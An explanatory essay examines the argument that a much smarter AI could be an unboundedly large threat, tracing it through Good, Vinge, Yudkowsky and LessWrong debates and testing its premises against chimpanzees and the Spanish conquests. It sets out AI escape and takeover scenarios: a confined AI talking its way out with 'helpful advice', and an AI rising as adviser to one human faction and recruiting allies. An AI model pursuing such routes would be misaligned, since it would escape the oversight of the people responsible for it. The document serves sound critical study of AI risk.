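# The argument that a much smarter AI could be an arbitrarily large threat, and whether it supports building Friendly AI

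## What the argument says and where it came from

The asymmetry argument is about what happens when one agent is much more intelligent than the agents around it. An agent is anything that picks actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, an animal, a company or a suitable computer program. The smarter agent can think of actions that the others can't think of and therefore can't guard against. If the gap is wide enough, then, the smarter agent can do more or less as it likes, and nothing the others set up beforehand will stop it. Some people who worry about artificial intelligence conclude that a machine much smarter than humans would be a threat of unknown and perhaps unlimited size, and that its builders should give it benevolent goals before switching it on. A machine with such goals is called a "Friendly AI".

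No single text is the standard statement of this argument. Its pieces lie scattered across some sixty years of essays, papers and forum quarrels, and different writers lean on different pieces. In full it has eight steps:

1. Agents differ in cognitive flexibility.
2. A more flexible agent has a wider range of conceivable actions.
3. A weaker agent cannot prepare for actions that lie outside its own range.
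4. The range has no nearby upper limit.
5. An agent's power grows with its range.
6. So a much smarter agent is an arbitrarily large threat to weaker ones.
7. Only the smarter agent's own goals would restrain it.
8. So people should build Friendly AI.

Cognitive flexibility is an agent's ability to learn new domains, form new concepts and combine them into plans. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety theory, gives the example that bees build hives and beavers build dams, but no beaver can study a hive and work out how to build a stronger dam with a honeycomb structure. An agent's range of conceivable actions is the set of plans it can think of and evaluate, as opposed to the set that physics allows. Power is the ability to bring about the outcomes one prefers, including against opposition. Most writers picture the "much smarter agent" as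 a superintelligence, an agent that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. A Friendly AI is a superintelligence designed to have goals that lead it to benefit humans and to keep doing so as it changes.

Premises 1 and 2 are close to common sense. Premise 3 is much more doubtful, because people often prepare for things they haven't imagined. A locked door, for example, stops burglars whose plans the householder never thought about. The premise holds only if general precautions like this fail too.

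The argument needs premise 5 to get from thinking of a plan to carrying it out. The computer scientist Ernest Davis attacked this premise in a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, part of a reading guide to the book, reports that Davis objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. One reason it might not is that a plan can require an enabling technology, meaning a tool or process the agent needs before the plan can have physical effects.

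Premise 7 usually rests on two further claims. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence needn't be kind. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different goals would want the same means, such as resources and survival, so even a machine with a harmless-sounding goal might compete with us for what humans need.

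### Three readings of "arbitrarily large"

Mathematicians call a quantity arbitrarily large when, for any number you name, some case exceeds it, even if every case is finite. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who did most to spread the idea of Friendly AI, used the phrase in roughly this way in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He wrote that success and failure would both have arbitrarily large consequences, depending on how powerful the AI was, and that the consequences grow the further one looks into the future. Other people use the phrase to mean other things. To distinguish these meanings, let *H* stand for the worst harm that a given superintelligence could do to humanity.

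On the literal reading, *H* is infinite. This is probably false, since an agent inside the universe can reach only a finite amount of matter and energy, and nobody needs it to be true for any practical purpose. In a reply to XiXiDu's *A Primer On Risks From AI* (2012), a commenter called Dmytry made this point about computing power, arguing that a conventional computer could only square or cube today's processing power before it exhausted the universe's resources.

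A second reading is about what the weaker side knows. It says there is no number *B* for which humans could establish in advance that *H* is at most *B*. This reading best fits premises 3 and 4, and it is what "arbitrarily large threat" properly means in step 6. Arbital puts it cautiously, saying that when an agent knows rules of the world that its observers don't, the observers may be unable to set low upper bounds on its success. It compares them to people of the 10th century trying to work out a ceiling for the technology of the 20th. The word "low" is needed because humans know enough physics to set some very high bounds, though they may lack one low enough to reassure them.

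The last reading is about lethality. Let *D* be the harm that would destroy humanity or leave it permanently helpless. The claim is then that *H* is at least *D*, which doesn't depend on whether anyone can find a bound on *H*. Two states with nuclear weapons can each destroy the other, and generals on both sides can estimate the damage quite well. Conversely, the owner of a sealed crate may be unable to say how dangerous its contents are, even if it holds only old newspapers. So failing to find a bound on *H* is no evidence that *H* is large. Inferring "it's enormous" from "we can't bound it" is probably the easiest mistake to make with this argument.

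Lethality is enough for the practical conclusion. If there is a serious chance that a superintelligence could destroy the people deciding whether to switch it on, and that they couldn't stop it, they already have reason to settle the question of its goals first. Harm beyond *D* adds nothing for people who would be dead at *D*, unless they also count the future generations who would never live. The lethal reading also works with a weaker premise 4, in which the range of conceivable actions can have a nearby limit as long as that limit is above whatever it takes to beat humanity. XiXiDu suggested that humans might find themselves at the mercy of an AI only slightly more capable than they are. However, the lethal reading requires positive evidence of what intelligence can do, while the second reading required only ignorance.

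### Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky

The statistician I. J. Good supplied the idea of the widening gap in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. Although the paper is the founding text of the worry, it begins by claiming that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Some quotations of the passage leave out that condition. In a 1959 IBM research lecture, Good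 had already come close to step 8 by saying that the important thing would be to give such machines the aim of serving human beings.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, didn't believe that a machine much smarter than people would be docile. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. He argued that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He also didn't think people could lock it up. He compared it to a person confined to a house, with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

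The prisoner in the house can't conceive of a wider range of actions than the masters can, but has more time to search that range. The picture therefore supports a different premise from the one it seems to support. Vinge recognized this and called mere speed "weak superhumanity". To illustrate the strong kind, Vinge imagined a dog's mind running very fast and asked whether a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight. The asymmetry argument needs strong superhumanity, and Vinge admitted it was hard to say anything precise about that.

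Vinge also considered building rules into the machine's mind. He expected this to fail because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than unrestricted ones, which commercial competition would then favour.

Yudkowsky took the idea of a runaway machine and treated it as an engineering problem. *Creating Friendly AI* was published in June 2001 by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It is about how to get AI systems to benefit humans and not harm them once they are advanced enough to make real-world plans, or "perhaps far beyond" that point. Yudkowsky ruled out any solution that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because it would fail in the long term. He also considered lists of prohibitions inadequate. The AI had to want to learn what friendliness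 is, and to keep wanting this while it rewrote itself.

Yudkowsky assumed that nobody could restrain the machine by force because he considered this the conservative assumption. He compared it to planning a toll bridge, where a cautious accountant assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, mostly fifteen-ton trucks. He argued that the designer of a Friendly AI should likewise assume that the machine will reach superintelligence in weeks or hours, have its own advanced nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules) and give nobody a chance to shut it down. These assumptions make sense as a safety margin, but a designer can adopt them without believing they are true, so they aren't findings about what will happen.

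The book's default scenario is a single self-improving AI with, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". Yudkowsky called an extremely rapid takeoff the most likely course of events as well as the most cautious assumption. The claim that it is the most likely needs evidence that the toll bridge example can't provide.

Bostrom's book later brought the last steps of the argument to a wider audience. In *TheCentralArgument Map*, a diagram of the book's reasoning, the only method of control with a chance of avoiding a takeover is "motivation selection", which means shaping the machine's goals.

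### The exchange of 2010

By 2010 outsiders were asking to see the whole argument in one place. One of them was Alexander Kruel, who wrote as XiXiDu on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing. Kruel's earlier post, *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, had drawn more than 500 comments. In *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, posted on 1 November 2010, Kruel asked the Singularity Institute for a concise, mathematical account of why it put Friendly AI first. Kruel wanted formulas with variables, so that readers could put in their own estimates, and a comparison with other risks to human survival.

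One question on Kruel's list is central to the asymmetry argument: could superhuman intelligence and cognitive flexibility alone be a serious risk if enabling technologies such as advanced nanotechnology did not exist? This calls for a defence of premise 5 that does not rely on such technologies. If the danger comes from intelligence combined with powerful tools, its size depends on which tools exist or are within reach, and people may be able to say something about that in advance.

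The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had given the name "the Scary Idea" to the institute's view that anyone who builds advanced AI without a provably friendly design will very probably end the human race. In a comment under *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, he predicted that a formal version of the argument would disappoint both camps. He thought each premise was so uncertain that the conclusion would also be very uncertain, and would support neither the Scary Idea nor complacency.

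Another commenter, pjeby, replied that the argument is short enough to spell out on the spot, and did so. It begins with the claim that an AI at least as smart as a human, and able to improve itself, will do so whenever that serves its goals, and that the improved version will do the same. A good programmer's ability, a faster clock and a lot of computing power would be enough to start with, even without superhuman insight, because the AI could write and manage specialised problem-solvers for one domain after another.

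The next step in the argument is that a much smarter AI would be unpredictable. People are bad at guessing what other people will do, pjeby noted, even though they are so alike, and such an AI would be very unlike them. It could gain power by manipulating humans, inventing technologies, using resources more efficiently, "or something we haven't thought of". On this argument, you can't control what you can't predict, and if you can't control something vastly more powerful than you, you had better make sure that it cares about you. An AI cares only about what its programming makes it care about, and it could cause disaster through indifference, without any hatred, just as people step on ants because they are busy with something else.

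The remark about control is the weak part of the argument. A casino can't predict where the roulette ball will land, but it controls its takings very well. For the argument to work, pjeby needs the narrower claim that people can't control something that is unpredictable, capable and working against them.

The passage on routes to power is cleverer. pjeby wrote that finding fault with one route doesn't defeat the argument, because there are others. A critic would need a general reason why more intelligence never means more power. Humans are a counterexample to any such reason, but they don't show that intelligence keeps yielding power well past the human level, as premise 5 requires. A critic can doubt that while accepting that intelligence yielded plenty of power up to that level.

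In the same discussion pjeby, who wrote one of the most compact statements of the danger, claimed no connection with the institute and professed scepticism about Friendly AI, with too many doubts about its feasibility to list. Kruel (XiXiDu) moved partway in the other direction. Asked in 2012 about the arguments in the primer, Kruel said they were strong enough to justify the existence of an organisation like the Singularity Institute, but admitted flinching from them.

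### Predicting the win without predicting the moves

Premises 2 and 3 now have a technical name. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when others can't hold all of its possible strategies in their own minds. This always depends on the observer and the domain. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice within the game, but the novice knows that it won't knock the board over.

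Some domains are too simple for the argument to apply. Anyone who knows the basic strategies of tic-tac-toe can hold any opponent to a draw, however intelligent. On Arbital, the key premise is that the domain is "rich", meaning that extra thinking keeps turning up better solutions. A problem with one good answer hidden among countless equally bad ones isn't rich, and a superintelligence might do no better on it than a human.

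There is also a strong form, in which the agent uses facts that the observer lacks. Yudkowsky suggests that an 11th-century householder shown a sketch of an air conditioner wouldn't recognise it as a way to cool a house. The example also bears on Kruel's question, because a modern engineer stranded in the 11th century could conceive of an air conditioner but would still have no compressor, refrigerant or electricity.

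An AI can surprise people without being smarter than they are. Yudkowsky points out that an AI could be uncontainable while less competent than a human overall, just because it searches among options that humans find hard to handle. So the argument needs a way to tell the surprises of a stronger mind from those of a merely odd one. *Expected Creative Surprises* (Yudkowsky, 2008) offers one in a thought experiment. Suppose that Yudkowsky, a weak chess player, assigns a probability to every move that the former world champion Garry Kasparov might make in each position of a game. A computer then chooses its moves at random, with exactly those probabilities. Yudkowsky's forecast for the computer is identical to his forecast for Kasparov on every turn, yet he expects to beat the computer easily and to lose badly to Kasparov.

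If the random player makes a move to which Yudkowsky gave a tiny probability, it is most likely a blunder, but if Kasparov makes one, he has most likely seen something Yudkowsky missed. *Vingean uncertainty*, a reference article on the same problem, explains that a strong player who picks move *a* over move *b* has estimated that P(win | *a*) > P(win | *b*), so an unexpected choice is evidence that the move is better than it looked. A list of probabilities for single moves leaves that evidence out.

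People often rely on this sort of prediction. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can confidently predict where the car will end up without knowing which way it will turn at any junction. One commenter there found this unremarkable, since anyone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on.

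The prediction holds only if you know that your friend wants you to catch your flight, plans well enough to get you there and knows the city. If you don't know what the driver wants, you can predict only that the driver will arrive somewhere the driver wants to be, which is why a superintelligence's goals matter so much in steps 7 and 8. Competence is also hard to judge in advance. People are confident in Kasparov because of his long record of games, and a machine that nobody has built has no record. Still, the example counts against the most sweeping form of premise 3. *Vingean uncertainty* explicitly rejects the idea that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

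### Why the gap might be large

The usual reason for expecting a gap wide enough to matter is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and each improvement helps it find the next. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues summarize Good as saying that machines that had made themselves smarter would spot still further opportunities. Whether this leads to an explosion depends on the returns to each improvement. Arbital describes the explosive case as one where, for a while, each amount *x* of improvement triggers more than *x* of further improvement. If *r*, the ratio of each gain to the one before it, stays above 1, the gains grow until something outside the process stops them. If *r* stays at one half, a first gain of *x* leads to a total gain of only *x*/(1 − *r*), or 2*x*. The definition of intelligence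 doesn't determine *r*. One commenter beneath *What I would like the SIAI to publish* noted that first prototypes have tended to accomplish little, even for machine tools and computers, which people use to make their own successors. The asymmetry would also affect the self-improving AI, because according to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an agent has to approve its successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

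### Where each premise meets evidence

People most often support premise 5 with two examples: human dominance over chimpanzees and the fall of large empires to small invading forces. Persuasion is a test of whether the premise holds for an agent that can use only words, and molecular nanotechnology is a test of whether it holds when everything depends on an enabling technology. The dispute over threats that nobody has listed tests premise 3.

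Chess and Go bear on premises 2 and 3 because their fixed rules make it possible to measure how far a stronger player outclasses a weaker one. Mathematics also bears on premise 2, since it can show whether AI systems reach ideas that people had missed, and it has far more room for new ideas than either game. Forecasts of weather and human affairs are the hardest cases for premise 4, since extra intelligence may help very little there.

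The evidence on premise 7 is how stronger agents have treated weaker ones. Pascal's mugging, a puzzle about tiny probabilities of vast harms, shows the problem with taking "arbitrarily large" in step 6 as a reason to act however unlikely the harm is. Step 8 depends on how Friendly AI compares with the alternatives, which include limiting what such machines can do and not building them.

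## Chimpanzees and conquered empires

Premise 5 claims that power grows with the range of conceivable actions. Nobody has dealt with a superintelligence, so defenders of the premise have to argue from cases that seem similar, chiefly human dominance over chimpanzees and the Spanish conquests of the early 1500s.

### Humans and chimpanzees

A human brain has a volume of about 1,350 cubic centimetres, and a chimpanzee's has about 400. About 1.2% of the letters differ between matching stretches of the two species' DNA, or about 4% if you also count stretches that only one species has. These differences evolved over six or seven million years, a short time for evolution. Today there are more than eight billion humans and at most about 300,000 wild chimpanzees, whose survival depends on what humans decide about logging and hunting. Physical strength can't explain humans' dominance, because a chimpanzee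 is stronger than a person of the same weight.

So a modest change to one kind of brain seems to have given one species control over the fate of another. XiXiDu gave the example of chimpanzees who can't stop a company from clearing their forest. Chimpanzees have no concept of a company or a logging permit, so they can't prepare for either, just as premise 3 requires.

There is also no sign that the human brain is the best possible. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that it has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, with neurons that fire at most hundreds of times a second. XiXiDu suggested that human intelligence might even be the minimum, since evolution would not have pushed it further once people could survive and reproduce. If a threefold difference in brain size put humans so far ahead of chimpanzees, a machine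 without these limits might be much further ahead of humans. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this worry "the gorilla problem".

Carlsmith finds the argument suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. Katja Grace (2022) makes the same point in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* with elephants, which don't rule gnats. If power rose steadily with intelligence, chimpanzees should have at least some control over mice. The pattern looks more like a threshold that only humans crossed. But then the human case is evidence of a single jump in power, and premise 5 needs further jumps, or at least a continued increase, above the human level.

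Carlsmith has other reservations. Human control over other species has limits; rats, for example, are hard to get rid of. More importantly, people will choose many features of the machines they build, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. Whether people can choose well enough is a separate question.

### Brains or culture

The main rival explanation is that humans are powerful because they share and accumulate what they learn. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the stone age, with Bob, an average American of the 21st century. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Most of what Bob enjoys came from the intelligence of Alice and the millions of people who lived between them, rather than his own. Bob's society also coordinates far better than Alice's, with banks and instant messages instead of occasional meetings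 between tribes.

Population figures support Grace. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, with brains of about the present size for most of that time. Yet 12,000 years ago there were only a few million people. The population has since grown more than a thousandfold, while the human brain has stayed essentially the same.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made the best-known case for this view in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Some of his evidence comes from lost explorers such as Robert Burke and William Wills, who starved in the Australian interior in 1861, where the Yandruwandha people had long made a living. The explorers ate a fern called nardoo, as the Yandruwandha did, but apparently didn't follow the whole method of preparing it, which removes most of a substance that destroys vitamin B1. They weren't stupid, but nobody could have worked out that method in a few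 hungry weeks. Henrich also cites experiments in which two-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on puzzles about space, quantity and cause, but far better at learning from a demonstration.

Henrich's most disputed example is Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and Henrich argued that its few thousand inhabitants gradually lost skills such as making bone tools because there were too few people to sustain them. Critics such as Dwight Read answered that toolkits depend mainly on the environment, and in 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that the evidence linking population size to cultural complexity was weak. The psychologist Steven Pinker gives individual reasoning a larger role than Henrich does, since hunters also work out for themselves how animals behave and how traps work. These critics dispute how culture accumulates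 and how much thinking it takes, but none of them believes that a modern person could rebuild much of modern life alone.

Still, chimpanzees have had just as long to build up a culture. They pass on a few tricks, such as fishing for termites with sticks, but these don't add up to anything larger. Something about human minds allowed culture to accumulate, so intelligence must be part of the explanation.

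A toy model shows how both claims can be true. Suppose that in each generation a population forgets a share *l* of what it knows and makes discoveries equal to a share *g*. Its stock of knowledge is then multiplied by 1 − *l* + *g*. With *l* at 5% and *g* at 4%, the stock shrinks by 1% per generation, so knowledge never accumulates. If a small mental difference raises *g* to 6%, the stock instead grows by 1% per generation, and after a thousand generations it is about 21,000 times larger.

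If something like this happened, the gulf between humans and chimpanzees greatly overstates the gap between one human mind and one chimpanzee mind. It would also explain the mice, because knowledge doesn't accumulate among either chimpanzees or mice. Among humans it already does. A smarter agent might have a higher *g* and pull ahead faster, but the model gives no reason to expect a second change of sign.

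Grace also offers some evidence from within our own species. People with an IQ of 130 apparently earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is far too small an advantage to let them seize power. Grace doubts the objection that all humans are close together on the scale of intelligence, because in chess the distance from the worst players to the best is large compared with the distance from random moves to amateur play. But earnings are a poor measure of the power intelligence can bring, since clever people live under laws and among others about as clever as they are.

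### The conquest of Mexico and Peru

The second comparison avoids some of these problems because both sides were human. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. *Conquest of the Incas* (Lakeman, 2025) puts the population of the Aztec Empire at about 6 million and the Inca Empire at maybe 10 million. Cortés reached the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, and took the emperor Moctezuma hostage in his own palace. In the summer of 1520 the inhabitants drove out the Spaniards, who suffered heavy losses. The Spaniards returned the following May with a much larger army, and the city surrendered on 13 August 1521 after a 75-day siege, according to Origins' *The Fall of Tenochtitlan*.

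Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. On 16 November, at Cajamarca, he invited the emperor Atahualpa to a meeting and ambushed him. The Spaniards killed at least 2,000 of the emperor's mostly unarmed followers and took him prisoner. They gave orders through him for some months, then killed him and ruled through puppet emperors. One of these, Manco Inca, escaped and led a rebellion that nearly retook Cuzco. The last Inca stronghold held out until 1572.

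On paper, Cortés faced about 12,000 people for every man he had, and Pizarro about 60,000. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020), an AI researcher who warns that he is no historian, uses these campaigns to argue that an AI starting in a laboratory with hardly any resources would not necessarily need godlike technology to overcome the rest of the world. The conquistadors also began with almost nothing. Their equipment and cunning were better than their opponents', but not enormously so, and they knew very little about the countries they were invading. They also fought one another. Cortés was acting illegally and had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him.

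Historians have disputed this kind of story for several decades. In *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (2021), an essay for Oxford University Press, Matthew Restall writes that Spaniards made up less than 1% of the attackers during the siege. Kokotajlo gives similar figures, with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 allied warriors against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. So nobody fought at odds of 12,000 to one, and in the decisive battle the two armies may have been about the same size. Dyck says in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (2024), a review of eight recent books, that asking how a small group of Spaniards beat massive empires is itself misleading.

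Carballo (2021) explains in *Native conquistadors* that the allies had their own reasons to fight. The city-state of Tlaxcala had resisted the Aztecs for decades and saw a chance to overturn the existing order. It supplied tens of thousands of seasoned warriors, along with food, shelter and knowledge of the country. Carballo thinks the empire could not have collapsed without such allies.

Kokotajlo accepts most of this and builds it into the theory. Kokotajlo's later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, describes a military takeover as a diplomatic process of getting people to obey you. The newcomer wins one fight, gains allies and uses them in the next. An AI might likewise begin as the adviser to one human faction and be giving that faction orders by the end of the conflict. This makes takeover easier to imagine than a war of robots against humans. It also means that the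 weaker side would supply nearly all the force and could refuse to supply it.

Restall argues that the Spanish conquest was only beginning in August 1521. Tetzcoco and Tlaxcala were in a position to dominate the region, the thousand or so Spaniards were far from ruling Mexico, and campaigns in and around the former empire continued for another 26 years. Kokotajlo's remark that Cortés ruled Mexico within two years therefore overstates the speed of the conquest. But the Spaniards eventually prevailed, over the objections of some of the people who had helped them to power. An AI takeover that took a few decades would be little better than one that took two years, although it would leave more time to notice and resist.

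### Disease, weapons and cunning

Many readers bring up disease first. Smallpox reached Mexico after Cortés did, and it struck his allies as well as his enemies. In Peru, an epidemic, probably also of smallpox, had killed the previous emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived. Two of the emperor's surviving sons fought a civil war from 1529 to 1532, and Pizarro met the winner just after it ended.

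Kokotajlo thinks disease helped mainly by causing chaos that the invaders could exploit. Even if it had killed nine tenths of the population, Cortés would still have faced 1,200 people per soldier, and Pizarro 6,000. But an empire that loses nine tenths of its people probably keeps less than a tenth of its strength, because its generals die, its harvests rot, and people may stop obeying whoever is left. The epidemics also have no counterpart in premise 5, since nobody on the Spanish side conceived of them as a weapon.

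Historians disagree more about technology. Camilla Townsend, in *Burying the White Gods* (2003), treats it as central to the conquest and counts ships, horses, navigation and printing presses as well as guns. She traces the technological gap to farming. People in Eurasia had protein-rich crops such as wheat and peas much earlier than Mexicans had a usable form of maize, so they had been settled for longer and had accumulated more inventions. On this account, intelligence played no part in the gap, and the conquest of Mexico is another case of accumulated culture giving one side the advantage, this time between two groups of humans.

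Restall gives weapons a smaller role. According to SuperSummary's study guide to his *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, guns were of little use in humid country and cannons were hard to move, so the steel sword was the only weapon that gave a clear advantage. Skeletons from Peru also suggest that local people did much of the killing. Pringle (2010), in *Francisco Pizarro's Forgotten Army?*, quotes a study which found that most skull injuries from around the time of death probably came from native clubs and maces, and only a few from Spanish weapons. Pringle adds that the Spaniards may have picked up some clubs themselves.

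Cunning matters most to the asymmetry argument because, of the factors in the conquests, it is the closest to a difference in what actions each side could conceive of. Kokotajlo asks whether 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, taught them to use it and gone home. He doubts it, and concludes that the Spaniards were also better at strategy and diplomacy. He attributes this to experience. Pizarro could copy what Cortés had done, and both could learn from earlier Spanish conquests, whereas the Aztecs and Incas had never met invaders from another continent.

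Restall has a lower opinion of Cortés, whom he considers "a mediocre captain" who was incredibly lucky and survived a civil war among indigenous peoples, according to a HistoryNet review of a later book of his. Kokotajlo anticipates this objection and argues that if the conquistadors had no advantage in cunning, the conclusion is even stronger, because an AI wouldn't need one either. This reply supports the claim that small forces can take over large countries. But it weakens the case for premise 5, because a victory without superior cunning is no evidence of what superior cunning can do.

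Kokotajlo's third case helps separate these factors. Afonso de Albuquerque and the Portuguese seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand soldiers. Plague and civil war did not help them, and in several battles the enemy had more cannons. Kokotajlo found Afonso by predicting that there would be a third such conqueror and then looking for one, which is better than choosing examples from memory. However, Afonso wanted only ports, had better ships and could count on more help from home than Cortés or Pizarro. He also depended on local allies. A small, well-equipped force could therefore take a lot without the help of disease, though in this case it took a string of harbours rather than an empire.

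XiXiDu drew a stronger lesson from such history, saying that even the slightest advance lets one group dominate others. A commenter objected that technologically weaker groups have also resisted quite successfully. In January 1537, for example, Manco Inca's army beat 100 Spaniards and thousands of their auxiliaries at Ollantaytambo.

### Could the losers have imagined it?

Townsend finds little evidence that the Aztecs ever seriously believed Cortés was a returning god. That old story, if true, would be ideal support for premise 3, because the weaker side would have been helpless simply because it didn't understand what it faced. Townsend argues that the Aztecs saw the technological gap at once and responded intelligently. Dyck describes cases, collected by R. Alan Covey, in which Incas captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder.

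The kidnapping of Atahualpa is a better candidate. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk cited the geographer Jared Diamond's view that the Spaniards won by doing things outside the local frame of reference, and called this a weak kind of cognitive uncontainability. Another replied that the Incas understood deception perfectly well. Atahualpa could surely conceive of an ambush, but he misjudged whether 168 men surrounded by his army would dare to try one. That was a mistake about probability, and a cautious ruler could have avoided capture by keeping guests at a distance, even without knowing their plans.

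Tlaxcala fits premise 3 more closely. The Tlaxcaltecs fought the Spaniards, got to know them and made what looked like a sensible bargain. But Carballo explains that empires in their region demanded taxes and left a conquered city's politics and religion alone. The Tlaxcaltecs expected the same from Spain, which was starting to build an empire that governed directly. Their bargaining still achieved something, because they kept some self-government for the rest of the century.

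### A hundred people against Rome

In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, Kruel reverses the historical comparison by imagining 100 world-renowned scientists and military strategists sent back in time to fight the Roman Empire. The group represents an AI's initial resources, their knowledge represents what the AI could work out by thinking, and Rome represents our society. The visitors know that machine guns exist, but they can't build them, because modern devices depend on a whole industrial civilization. Even if each visitor arrived with a machine gun, Kruel argues, the Romans would adapt and the visitors would run out of ammunition.

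This is convincing as a picture of a frontal war. A hundred people can't hold a single city against a determined Roman army once the bullets are gone. The visitors can think of far more actions than the Romans can, but they lack the tools to carry out most of the extra ones.

But Cortés was short of supplies too, and he didn't win by firepower alone. The visitors could join a Roman civil war. In the year 69 alone Rome had four emperors, several of whom would have welcomed 100 strategists. Some modern knowledge also needs very little equipment. People in the ancient world could have obtained the charcoal, sulphur and saltpetre needed for gunpowder, and rules about clean water would keep an army healthier than its rivals. None of this would let the visitors "easily wipe away" the empire, which was Kruel's question, but it might let them run part of it after ten or twenty years, if they survived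 that long.

The thought experiment also makes the AI's position look harder than it would be. The 100 visitors are cut off from the civilization that makes their tools, while an AI would start inside the civilization that built it. Kruel recognized this and argued that an AI would need either the help of that whole civilization or advanced nanotechnology. He thought its makers would notice if it tried to build its own companies. So the question is how much help an AI could get without its helpers understanding what the help was for.

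### Intelligence, knowledge, tools and numbers

The cleanest test of whether intelligence brings power would compare two groups that differ only in intelligence. The groups in each of these comparisons also differ in many other ways.

| Stronger or invading side | Intelligence | Knowledge | Tools | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans against chimpanzees | Far ahead | Far ahead | Far ahead | Far ahead today |
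| Spaniards against the Aztecs and Incas | About equal | More experience of conquest, less of the country | Somewhat ahead | Far behind until they found allies |
| 100 modern people against Rome | Perhaps a little ahead | Far ahead | Ahead until the ammunition runs out | Far behind |

Humans and chimpanzees differ in many ways besides intelligence, so comparing them can't show how much of the result is due to intelligence alone. In the conquests, the two sides were about equally intelligent. The conquests are evidence that a small group with a moderate lead in tools and experience can overcome a large one if its opponents are divided, and they support premise 5 only if greater intelligence can provide the same advantages. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI's intelligence might give it the same benefits as the conquistadors' experience. The Rome case isolates knowledge, and suggests that knowledge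 is much less useful than it seems without tools or friends.

An AI could have several of these advantages together. Carlsmith notes that a processor's clock runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times as fast as a neuron can fire, and that light in a cable travels about a million times faster than a nerve signal. These ratios compare parts, and a machine may need a great many cycles for one thought, so they don't show that it would think ten million times as fast as a person. But they are large enough that it could still think faster than we do, and it wouldn't get tired.

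Copying matters at least as much, because it can quickly increase the number of capable AIs. Raising and educating one engineer takes about twenty years, whereas a trained AI can run on a second set of computers as soon as somebody provides them. Each copy begins with everything the original learned. Machines might therefore be very good at cultural learning too, which weakens the objection that human success came from culture. Grace's best guess is that AI systems would easily beat humans at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating with one another.

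Thinking faster has limits that copying doesn't remove. Kruel asks whether a chimpanzee's brain would quickly reach human intelligence if it ran a million times faster, much as Vinge asked about the dog. He also points out that many discoveries depend on experiments, and thinking faster doesn't shorten an experiment that has to wait for a crop to ripen.

Grace objects that we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat smarter than one person to produce better weapons than 100,000 people can. The Manhattan Project took about that many people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. The exception is work that depends on the few best minds, such as a mathematical problem too hard for everyone, where an AI slightly better than the best human would be ahead of the whole species. For most other purposes, the power of AI systems depends on how much thinking they do in total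 and how much of it goes towards their own ends. Grace thinks that systems only slightly more capable in total than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems equal to a million human civilizations probably could.

Copying an AI doesn't give it tools or social standing. Much of a person's power depends on what society allows, such as owning property, signing contracts or holding office. Grace argues that if AI systems work without wages and their owners keep the proceeds, the systems may not gain power step by step as a rising human would. Kokotajlo thinks a related advantage, the claim to represent a great king, may have got Cortés his first audiences. An AI would have to borrow its standing from the people or companies it works for, and they can withhold it if they see a reason to.

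### The silent sky

These comparisons all come from Earth. In *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, Kruel looked for evidence beyond it. If intelligent species tend to build machines that escape control and use everything within reach for their own goals, some of those machines should have left visible traces elsewhere. Astronomers have found no rebuilt galaxies or stars enclosed in machinery. Why we see no sign of other intelligent life is a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. Kruel took this absence as a reason to doubt that runaway AI is the greatest danger humanity faces.

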